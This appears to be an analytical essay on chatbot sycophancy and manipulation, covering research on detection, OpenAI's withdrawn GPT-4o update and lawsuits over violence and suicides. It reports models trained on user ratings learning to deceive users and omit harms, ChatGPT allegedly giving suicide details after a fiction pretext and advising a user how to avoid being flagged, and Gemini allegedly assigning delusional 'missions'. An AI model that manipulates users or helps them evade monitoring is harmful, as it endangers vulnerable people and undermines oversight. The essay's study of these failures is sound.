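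Many users also report that chatbots help them. Young people often say they find it easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor or psychologist. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with being on a waiting list. The result may not carry over to ordinary chatbots, which are not built for therapy. For most people, sycophancy may be only a nuisance. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses how users discuss sycophancy in ChatGPT. Many found the flattery merely irritating, and about 1.4% of the discussion concerned something like addiction.

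Selection can't explain everything, because Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the agreeable or critical model at random. The difference in their certainty therefore came from the replies. It also held after controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, which suggests that people don't have to be unusually vulnerable to be affected. Nobody has shown that such small effects add up over months to a delusion or an attack.

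The two explanations are also compatible. If vulnerable people use chatbots most, and agreement affects them more strongly than others, then the people at greatest risk are exposed to the most agreement.

Researchers could separate the effect of a chatbot's agreement from selection by randomly giving half of a group of heavy users a less sycophantic version for several months, and measuring everyone's beliefs, relationships and symptoms before and after. All the participants would have selected themselves in the same way, so any difference that developed between the groups would be due to the agreement. This design would also avoid the ethical problem of exposing people at risk to more flattery than they would otherwise get. If the groups stayed alike, selection would be the more likely explanation, provided the trial was large enough to detect a modest effect.

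Delusions and violence are too rare to study in a trial of ordinary size. An abrupt change to a popular model could serve as a natural experiment instead, since users do not choose when it is updated. If crises became more common among its users just after the model became more sycophantic, but not among similar users of a rival product, selection would be a poor explanation for the increase. Only the companies have the data needed for this comparison.

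Chat logs can also help by showing who first raised each idea, but they could not show whether Dana would have bought the boat anyway. Every user in the logs that Moore and colleagues collected had reported harm. Without logs from similar people who came to no harm, we can't tell whether it is unusual for 70% of messages to be sycophantic.

### Can it be manipulation if nothing intends it?

One argument against calling it manipulation is that, in ordinary usage, a manipulator wants something from the victim and chooses words to get it. A model that agrees with everyone has no such plan. When it told Dana that she didn't belong at a desk, it stood to gain nothing from her buying the boat. On this view, the model is more like a badly designed product. The developer may have been careless in training it, but carelessness is a different fault from manipulation. Using the same word for both makes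 a fraudster who instructs a chatbot to empty someone's savings look no worse than an engineer who trusted thumbs-up ratings.

The opposing argument is that behaviour can have a function without anyone intending it. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, and biologists call this deception because it attracts the males that pollinate the flower, even though orchids have no intentions. A sycophantic reply can work in a similar way. Training kept that kind of reply because it led people to give higher ratings, whether or not the reply was good for them. The model that Williams and colleagues trained is the clearest example, because it treated people differently according to whether encouragement would win their approval.

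Williams and colleagues also looked for something closer to intent by having their model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive the user, nearly always for the user's supposed good. The researchers were right to draw no firm conclusion from this, because the reasoning a model writes down does not always reflect how it arrived at its answer.

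The functional view seems better for anyone trying to reduce harm, because a change in training can remove the behaviour whether or not there is an intention behind it. Akbulut and colleagues likewise measured manipulation without settling whether the model intended it. Intent still matters for blame, and it separates the fraudster from the careless engineer. The functional view does not make every agreeable reply manipulative. When Joel's app agreed that the manager had treated him badly, it may simply have been correct. But its remark about self-respect would count as manipulation even if no one at the company had imagined such a sentence.

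## Why manipulation is harder to detect

Calling the remark about self-respect manipulation is easier than building a program that would find it among millions of conversations. Finding it is probably also harder than finding Martin's recipe, for several reasons. Some of these reasons apply to the recipe too, so they don't all support the claim equally.

### No list of forbidden sentences

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process (getting around a person's capacity to reason) rather than its content. The same sentence, such as "You deserve better than this", could come from a manipulator or a good friend. A developer therefore can't list manipulative statements in advance the way it can list the chemical procedures its model must not explain.

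A classifier could still learn from examples if readers agreed on what they saw in the same conversation, but they generally agree only moderately. For *CLAIM* (2025), a study of using AI to analyse manipulation in courtroom dialogues, annotators marked which of 11 manipulative techniques each dialogue contained. Their agreement on 100 dialogues was 0.41, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also tried to limit their dataset, LegalCon, to material on which a majority agreed, so testing a program on it covers few of the most doubtful cases.

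*CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in longer conversations, had people and an AI judge score the same 1,680 dialogues. Some annotators gave scores anywhere from 0 to 120, while the judge's scores mostly fell between 20 and 40. After the researchers adjusted for these differences in range, the correlation between the judge's scores and the humans' was 0.459. One set of scores therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.459² ≈ 0.21), although the researchers call the result strong evidence of consistency.

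*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label what the chatbots did in each turn, and two of the researchers labelled 300 exchanges by hand. Gemini found only 31% of the turns that one researcher had marked as agreeing with a user's belief, and 46% of those that the other had marked. It tended to label them as validation instead. This is the result most relevant to Joel, because his app moved from validation ("I can see why you're angry") to agreement ("yes, she did it on purpose") in the second week. By comparison, OpenAI's monitor for dangerous biology caught 83.8% of a deliberately difficult set.

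Blunt manipulation is easier to detect than subtle manipulation. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings and used another model to judge the chatbots. That model could recognise encouragement of drug use or violence and agreement with extreme political views. It was less reliable when a chatbot steered someone away from a booking or played down the risks of something they were considering.

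### The same sentence to two people

Suppose a chatbot tells two people that they don't owe their families an explanation. One is a woman leaving a violent husband against her parents' wishes. The other is a man who has stopped taking his medication and whose sister keeps phoning to ask why. The advice may help the woman and harm the man, but a classifier given only that sentence can't distinguish the two cases.

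In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much such context matters. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money, and asked professionals in those fields to invent clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. An AI judge rated each answer twice, once with no information about the user and once with a client's profile. For highly vulnerable clients, adding the profile lowered the rating from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

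To test whether users could close the gap by supplying the missing details themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal details to each question. They chose either the details that users said they would be most likely to mention or those that professionals considered most relevant, and neither choice fully closed the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the researchers did not validate the judge against human ratings, and a profile full of debts and illnesses may lower the judge's score just by making risks more prominent. The study covered ordinary advice, not manipulation, but a monitor for manipulation would lack the same context.

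For both risks, whether a response is harmful can depend on who receives it. A virologist and a poisoner can ask the same question about dangerous biology, and providers can partly solve this problem by vetting scientists. They can't screen for vulnerability to manipulation in the same way, because no credential shows that a person is not lonely, unwell or easily led, and the people most at risk may be the least likely to say so.

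### Small steps and missing facts

Joel's app influenced him a little at a time, and most of its messages would have looked harmless if read one by one. Long conversations can also weaken safeguards. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its protections worked well in short exchanges but could become less reliable in long ones.

Letting a monitor read more of the conversation seems to help little if it still judges one turn at a time. *When Chatbots Accommodate* relabelled a fifth of its dialogues with between 4 and 16 turns of context. Switching to a different labelling model changed three to five times as many labels as quadrupling the context did. A monitor would have to compare Joel's beliefs in the first week with his beliefs in the fourth to detect what was happening to him.

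Gradual escalation is an obstacle mainly to detecting distorted beliefs. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, found that when a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. When users handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude, the pattern more often stayed the same throughout.

A chatbot can also mislead without stating anything false. Dana's chatbot could have told her, correctly, that canal holidays are popular and £40,000 is a fair price, but left out the mooring fees. Models can learn to do this. In one setting that Williams and colleagues built, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the chatbot learned to omit the bad consequences.

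People can recognise this kind of selection if they know what is missing. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026) tested how well models detect information manipulation in conversations. Two graduate students labelled 100 samples for the study and agreed on 83% of them, or 0.78 after allowing for chance. But they had the full packet of evidence for each sample, not just a clip of the conversation. A monitor would need something equivalent. It could look up mooring fees or a vaccine's side effects, but not what Joel's manager intended when she dismissed him, and the chat contains only Joel's account of that.

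### Satisfied users and delayed harm

Companies often can't rely on users to report manipulation, because users tend to give high ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement. Automated ratings may not help either. *Who's in Charge?* used 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, meaning ones that take over a user's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and a preference model (also called a reward model) selected the ones it rated highest. Although this model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, its selections changed the share of disempowering replies very little.

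But Martin would also give a thumbs-up to a poison gas recipe that worked. His satisfaction wouldn't make the recipe hard to detect, because nobody relies on user ratings to find such recipes. The delay before the harm wouldn't either. Martin would release the gas days after the conversation, somewhere the developer can't see, but a chemist can recognise a dangerous procedure before anyone uses it.

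The number of manipulative tactics in a conversation is a poor guide to its effect, so the best evidence of manipulation is often what happens afterwards. But users rarely report this, and those who have come to believe something false may not know that anything went wrong. High user ratings and delayed harm are serious obstacles to detection only because the text of the conversation is such weak evidence of harm.

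### The update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

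The checks before release mostly gave good results:

- OpenAI's standard tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, where a small number of users try the new version, they seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health.
- Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it felt slightly off.

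None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, though people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. The company relied on its favourable numbers despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an early company statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

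OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy before the release, so the episode doesn't show that sycophancy is undetectable. The company has since said that it will add such tests and will block a release based on its testers' judgement, even when the numbers look good. The testers did sense a problem, and the company confirmed it in only about three days, partly because the update changed the model for every user at once. If the model had flattered only a few susceptible people, the company would have received much less feedback.

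### What a test of 100 conversations misses

The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to do roughly that with simulated users. Suppose that 2% of real users draw out the behaviour, and that they do so in half of their conversations. It then appears in 1% of all conversations. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains no case at all is:

P(no case) = (1 − 0.02 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

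More than a third of such tests would find nothing. The tester needs 299 conversations to get the chance of finding nothing below 5%.

That assumes the tester recognises every case. If the grader detects only 31% of them, as Gemini did with one researcher's examples of agreement, a test of 100 conversations finds nothing 73% of the time, and the tester needs 965. Drawing the conversations from only a few users also makes a miss more likely. If ten users supply ten conversations each, the chance of finding nothing is about 82%, because most groups of ten include nobody from the susceptible 2%.

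Tests before release are often worse than random samples because testers write many of the prompts themselves. If none of the prompts contains the cues that trigger the behaviour, even a million prompts will not reveal it. Williams and colleagues think this is probably why standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in their models. The company that trained a model can search its training conversations, where the cues do occur, but outsiders usually cannot access them.

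This is less of a problem with dangerous information. A tester can check whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent by asking it, without first finding someone who intends to use one.

### Measuring it in real conversations

Two companies have tried to measure these problems among their users. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation might disempower someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements, or leading them to act in ways that do not fit their own values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as technical work. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe.

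Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. On the study's assumption of 100 million conversations a day, a chatbot with that rate would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of harm to users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to their actions in 0.018%. Most of the users with distorted beliefs showed no regret and kept believing them. The researchers think these rates are probably too low, because users may regret something without telling Claude. That is plausible, but they could check this part of the classifier on only a handful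 of real examples, so false alarms may offset some of the cases it missed.

The researchers checked the main ratings more thoroughly, against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a weak test because there are only four levels, and an error of one level can turn a mild case into a moderate one, which the study counts as a problem. The researchers also chose the 50 conversations to include many severe cases, so the check does not show what share of the severe ratings in ordinary traffic are wrong. In one error they noticed, a category for users who treat Claude as their master also included users who ordered Claude to call *them* master.

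The study has another gap that matters for Joel. Its first filter removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, on the grounds that a model should not empower such a person. So the researchers may not have counted a man whom Claude had helped persuade to carry out an attack.

OpenAI measured something different, namely how many of its users seem to be in trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports these estimates:

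| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that these shares of more than 800 million weekly users come to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added together.

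These estimates don't measure manipulation or show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, and in a population that large many people would be in crisis anyway. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and had outside mental health experts review its definitions, but it does not report how often its detectors are right. It warns that the cases are so rare that small changes in method can change the results a lot, and that finding a useful share of them means accepting false alarms.

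OpenAI reported on a related question, whether experts agree that a reply is desirable. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of the models' replies and agreed in 71% to 77% of cases. If they approved of about half the replies, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance. So even specialists reading the text often disagree about what a good reply is, and a classifier trained on their judgements will reflect that disagreement.

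### The cost of reading

Monitoring for manipulation also means reading conversations that people would hate a stranger to see. It differs from monitoring for weapons more in how private the conversations are than in how many need reading. In the Claude study, the first filter passed on about 7% of conversations for closer inspection, not much more than the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe for dangerous content passed on. But the 7% will include many conversations about marriages, illnesses and suicidal thoughts, and nearly all the people in them have done nothing wrong. If they expected someone to read what they wrote, some might stop confiding in a chatbot that was helping them.

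Protecting users' privacy makes the measurements worse. The Claude researchers used a tool that groups conversations and summarises each group, to study patterns without reading private chats, but noticed that the summaries did not always match the conversations. Privacy rules also limited them to single conversations, so they could not follow anyone like Joel from one evening to the next.

Anthropic limits how long it keeps data, so to study trends over a year, the researchers had to use conversations that users had chosen to rate, which it keeps for longer. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models had changed, different people had started giving ratings, or users had become more willing to talk about their troubles.

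### More evidence and more time

Joel's long conversations also give a monitor advantages it would not have with Martin. Once Martin has read a complete recipe, blocking the next message achieves little. Joel's app had a month to change its responses, and his messages recorded what he believed at each stage. Even a weak monitor would get many chances to detect a problem, although one that fails to flag the app's agreement the first time will probably keep missing it.

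A provider can also respond to Joel more gently than to Martin. A virologist loses an answer she needed when a filter wrongly refuses her, but little is lost if a chatbot asks Joel whether he has talked to a friend about his dismissal and he turns out not to be in trouble. A provider can therefore tolerate more false alarms in cases like Joel's, as long as an alarm only changes the tone of a reply and doesn't lead to a call to the police.

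OpenAI has tried to use these advantages. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user writes about wanting to hurt someone and asks a harmless-looking question a few days later, the model can use a note about the earlier message to answer more carefully. OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to make better use of earlier messages in the same conversation.

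In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests that ran over several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rates. If they are relative increases, rises from 20% to 30% and from 60% to 90% would both count as 50%. The conversations were also difficult cases designed for the test, so the results don't measure how often the system works in ordinary use.

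OpenAI also graded the notes, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistaken note about a user's intentions could affect how ChatGPT treats them in later conversations. The company reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and those written without, which suggests that the caution has little downside for most people.

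The system still checks for signs of danger in the user, not for manipulation by the model. It might have flagged Joel on the evening he first wrote about taking revenge on the manager, but it would have found nothing in the second week, when his app only agreed that she had acted on purpose. It would never have flagged Dana, because she risked only her savings and the system currently covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may later try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity. People can spread a dangerous request in those fields over several conversations, so dangerous information, like manipulation, does not always show up in a single answer.

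Organised influence campaigns are also easier to detect than Joel's app. A group that wants to sway an election with a chatbot has to produce a lot of text. It may open many accounts in the same week, pay for them with the same card, and send the same instruction thousands of times with only the names changed. An investigator can use these traces to connect the accounts without deciding whether any sentence is manipulative. If the group posts the results on social media, the platforms and outside researchers can look for the same repetition. An advertising agency running a lawful campaign might leave similar traces, so the investigator still has to find out who is behind the accounts and what they want, but can do this through ordinary investigative work, without reading a lonely person's diary.

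### Which kinds of manipulation escape monitoring

The claim that manipulation is harder to detect is strongest when a model leads a small number of users to believe or want something, and neither side mentions violence or self-harm. Dana's boat and most of Joel's month are examples. The messages contain nothing that a developer could have forbidden in advance, and whether they do harm depends on facts about the user that the monitor doesn't have. Tests before release may not include anyone like these users. This is true whether the idea came from the model or the user, because a monitor that overlooks agreement will overlook it in both cases.

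The claim that manipulation is harder to detect is only partly true when a model's behaviour changes for all users. OpenAI missed GPT-4o's sycophancy before release but found it within days afterwards. A developer that now tests for sycophancy should catch a shift of that size earlier, though perhaps not a smaller one.

The claim that manipulation is harder to detect is weak when an operator orders the persuasion and the model runs on the developer's servers. The order usually appears in the operator's instructions, which a program can read, and it applies to every conversation. An operator can disguise it, for example by telling a chatbot to "build loyalty" when the aim is to keep unhappy customers from leaving. An operator who runs an openly released model escapes the developer's monitoring, but so does someone who asks such a model about nerve agents.

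The claim that manipulation is harder to detect mostly fails when a user writes that he wants to kill someone and the model encourages him. Such an exchange is nearly as easy to recognise as dangerous instructions, and a provider has less excuse for missing it than for missing subtler manipulation.

Even at its strongest, the claim that manipulation is harder to detect applies more to identifying the people affected than to measuring a model's behavior. A classifier that misjudges many conversations can still show that one version of a model flatters people more than another, if its mistakes are similar for both. The developer can then retrain the worse version without knowing which users it was harming.

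## Real cases in which information and encouragement were mixed

Lawsuits start instead with a particular person who came to harm and work back to what a chatbot wrote. Martin and Joel are invented, which is why Martin needed only information and Joel only encouragement. In real cases, one chat history often contains both.

The table compares four of them. Most of what it lists under information and encouragement is allegation, and the companies dispute much of it.

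| | Florida State University | Raine | Gavalas | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Two people shot dead, April 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old, April 2025 | Suicide of a 36-year-old, October 2025 | Eight people killed, February 2026 |
| Intent before the chats | Unclear | Suicidal thoughts for years, by his own account | None reported | Unclear |
| Information | Weapons, and where and when to attack | Details of suicide methods | A place to attack, as part of an invented plot | How to avoid detection, and possibly how to make weapons |
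| Encouragement | Remarks about the publicity an attack would get | Validation, and advice to keep things from his family | "Missions", then death as a reunion | Replies that played along with violent fantasies |
| Safeguards | No intervention reported | Repeated advice to seek help, and hundreds of flagged messages | Statements that it was an AI, and crisis referrals | Account flagged, reviewed and closed |

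### A public fact can still be a reason

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five at Florida State University. Law enforcement officials say the accused man had consulted ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and the best place on campus to kill as many people as possible, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. He said ChatGPT helps people even when they are pursuing violence. Responding earlier to a suit by one victim's family, OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources on the internet, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity".

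That response makes a separate claim about each route. The claim that the information was public implies that ChatGPT gave him little uplift. That is probably true for questions about common ammunition. It is less convincing for a question such as when the student union is busiest, which he asked on the day of the attack, according to NewsOne's *Florida Attorney General Opening Investigation Into OpenAI After FSU Shooting*. The answer may also be public, but a person would have to piece it together for that one building.

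The defence also ignores that ChatGPT received all the questions. A librarian who lends someone a campus map doesn't know that he asked a gun shop about ammunition that morning, but ChatGPT had the shooter's earlier messages. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the widow of one victim argues ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied to another suit that it could not have known what he planned. Deciding who is right would require reading, in order, the more than 200 messages that prosecutors have collected.

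OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT did not encourage him is harder to judge. NewsOne reports that when he asked whether a shooting there would get national attention, ChatGPT replied that it would "probably break through the cycle" and offered to explore that angle further. Any journalist could have made this prediction, and it contains no praise for violence. But it gives a man who wants notoriety a reason to go ahead. OpenAI's denial could be accurate about every sentence ChatGPT wrote, and the conversation as a whole may still have strengthened his intent. It may not have, since he asked some of these questions on the day of the attack, when he had probably already decided.

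### Both routes in one chat history

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. By December he was telling it that he found the thought of suicide calming, and he took his own life the following April. His parents quote the conversations at length in their lawsuit against OpenAI (Raine and Raine, in *First Amended Complaint*).

They allege that from January, ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods in detail, sometimes after giving him crisis resources. Once, it resisted at first, then gave him the details when he said he was developing a character. ChatGPT itself had suggested that he might be asking because he was writing something.

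Adam's parents regard some messages in the same chat history as encouragement. ChatGPT advised Adam not to open up to his mother about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. It told him that he didn't owe anyone his survival and offered to help him write a farewell letter. After one suicide attempt, it reassured him and explained more about the method, so separate filters for dangerous information and encouragement would have processed the same exchange.

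Other replies discouraged suicide. In one, ChatGPT told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the suit, said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT. The parents' own filing supports this, quoting him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

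So ChatGPT probably did not give him the idea of suicide. His parents have a better case that it weakened what was holding him back, such as his wish for his family to notice. A person can have suicidal thoughts for years without deciding to act on them, and a chatbot can affect that decision even if it did not start the thoughts.

Both sides use counts that are less informative than they look. Advice to call a hotline does little good if the next message contains the details Adam asked for, so a conversation that includes such advice 100 times could still be dangerous. The parents point out that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. But ChatGPT's total presumably includes mentions made while urging him to get help, so it doesn't measure encouragement.

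The parents' figures on monitoring matter more. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. If they are right, OpenAI's software had detected that he was in danger, and the problem was the lack of an effective response to the flags.

### A plot that only the chatbot could have supplied

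Jonathan Gavalas began using Google's Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. According to his family's lawyers, the conversations began to resemble a romance within days. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* reports their claim that Gemini then gave him "missions" to free his sentient "AI wife". For one of them, he allegedly drove more than 90 minutes to a storage facility near Miami International Airport with knives and tactical gear. The alleged mission was to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot and stage an accident that left no witnesses.

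According to The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, the family's lawyers say nobody was attacked only because no truck came. They also allege that when Gavalas asked whether it was all a role-playing game, Gemini dismissed his doubt. That October, Gemini allegedly encouraged him to die so that they could be together, and he took his own life.

Google says it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm. The company says that in this case Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. This does not necessarily contradict the family's account. A reminder that Gemini is an AI could help someone who has mistaken it for a person, but Gavalas allegedly believed he was married to a conscious AI, which the reminder would not have challenged. The hotline referrals were more relevant to the danger he was in, but whether they could have helped depends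 on what Gemini wrote before and after them.

Gemini's alleged contribution was mostly persuasion. It supplied a real location, but the plot was fictional and Gavalas needed no instructions to use knives. If the logs match the family's account, the case that Gemini caused his drive to the airport is unusually strong, because no other source could have sent him to meet a truck that existed only in Gemini's story. The accused man in Florida, by contrast, could have learned about ammunition from a search engine or a library. It is less clear whether Gemini caused Gavalas's death, because a man with such severe delusions might have been in danger even without a chatbot.

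The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, also allege that ChatGPT persuaded their son towards suicide when he had no earlier intent. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives their account. He had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, mostly for homework and hobbies. In January he decided to read Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, they say, it steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later.

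The family says police found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named the long philosophical conversations as a contributing factor. That is important evidence, but a teenager can hide suicidal thoughts from everyone who knows him. It also matters who raised each idea. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes ChatGPT as leading him into these conversations "unprompted", although the family says he raised Stoicism first. A chatbot does nothing wrong by explaining Nietzsche to a curious boy, but it would be different if he kept asking about how to live and the chatbot kept returning to death. Only the full logs could show whether that happened.

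### Closing the account was not enough

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and passed it to human reviewers. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that it had closed the account for breaking its rules, but had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police.

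Some of the victims and their families dispute that account. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), they allege that the investigators who reviewed the conversations saw a credible threat of gun violence and recommended alerting the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part.

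The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites reporting by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised her on that account how to avoid being flagged again. If that is true, the model helped her evade OpenAI's monitoring.

In November 2026, OpenAI's lawyers argued that none of the more than 10,000 messages in the account mentioned the school. They added that her use had fallen from an average of about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). This makes it less likely that a reader of the messages could have foreseen this attack. But OpenAI had reportedly closed her first account because she discussed attacking a well-known shopping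 mall, so a warning could have been useful to the police even if it named the wrong target.

OpenAI has since changed its rules and says it would report the same account today, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. This is an admission that the old threshold was too high, but it does not establish that a report would have prevented the shooting. A lower threshold will also lead to police visits to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

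Much of what ChatGPT wrote to the Tumbler Ridge attacker was still under seal when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the logs on 3 December 2026. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she allowed narrow redactions, including for conversations that involved "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making explosives or other weapons. The logs therefore seem to contain some such guidance, but the attacker used guns, so it may have contributed nothing to the attack. The judge also said that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. Most public discussion of the case concerns the failure to warn, but it may also involve both dangerous information and encouragement.

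### Where the cases stood in December 2026

The reported rulings in these cases up to early December dealt with procedure and evidence. None decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

Raine is one of several similar California suits that appear in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). A San Francisco judge coordinated twelve cases in February, according to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a judge approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in August.

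OpenAI has asked Judge Corley to dismiss all 41 Tumbler Ridge suits. It had earlier asked her to let British Columbia's courts handle them, and she scheduled a hearing on that request for 17 December. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that Uthmeier asked a judge in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures. He had opened a criminal investigation of the company before he filed the civil suit.

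Headlines can make procedural rulings sound like verdicts. One example is Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, about a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge ruled only that a federal suit could proceed alongside a similar one in state court.

Some suits may fail because their factual claims are wrong. James Gates claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times reports that prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence.

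### Helping and encouraging under the criminal law

Criminal lawyers distinguished encouraging a crime from helping with it long before chatbots existed. The American legal scholar Sanford Kadish explains in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985) that a person can share the guilt for someone else's crime by intentionally influencing the decision to commit it or by intentionally helping to carry it out. Courts need a separate doctrine for this because they do not usually think one person causes another's free choice the way a spark causes a fire. If a friend gives Martin a recipe for poisonous gas and Martin uses it to kill people, Martin's own decision comes between the recipe and the deaths. The doctrine of complicity still lets a court hold the friend responsible if the friend meant to help.

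An accomplice's help does not have to be necessary, which limits the defence that the information was public. In an 1894 Alabama case, a judge named Tally had stopped a telegram warning a man that killers were after him. The court held that Tally's help counted if it made the killing easier, even if the man would have died anyway. By the same reasoning, Martin's friend could not escape guilt by showing that every library had the recipe. Public availability matters much less to the guilt of a person who intended to help than to estimating how much risk a chatbot adds or proving in a lawsuit that it caused a death.

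No one can be charged as an accomplice to suicide, because suicide is not a crime. Prosecutors need a specific law against assisting suicide, or they have to charge a form of homicide.

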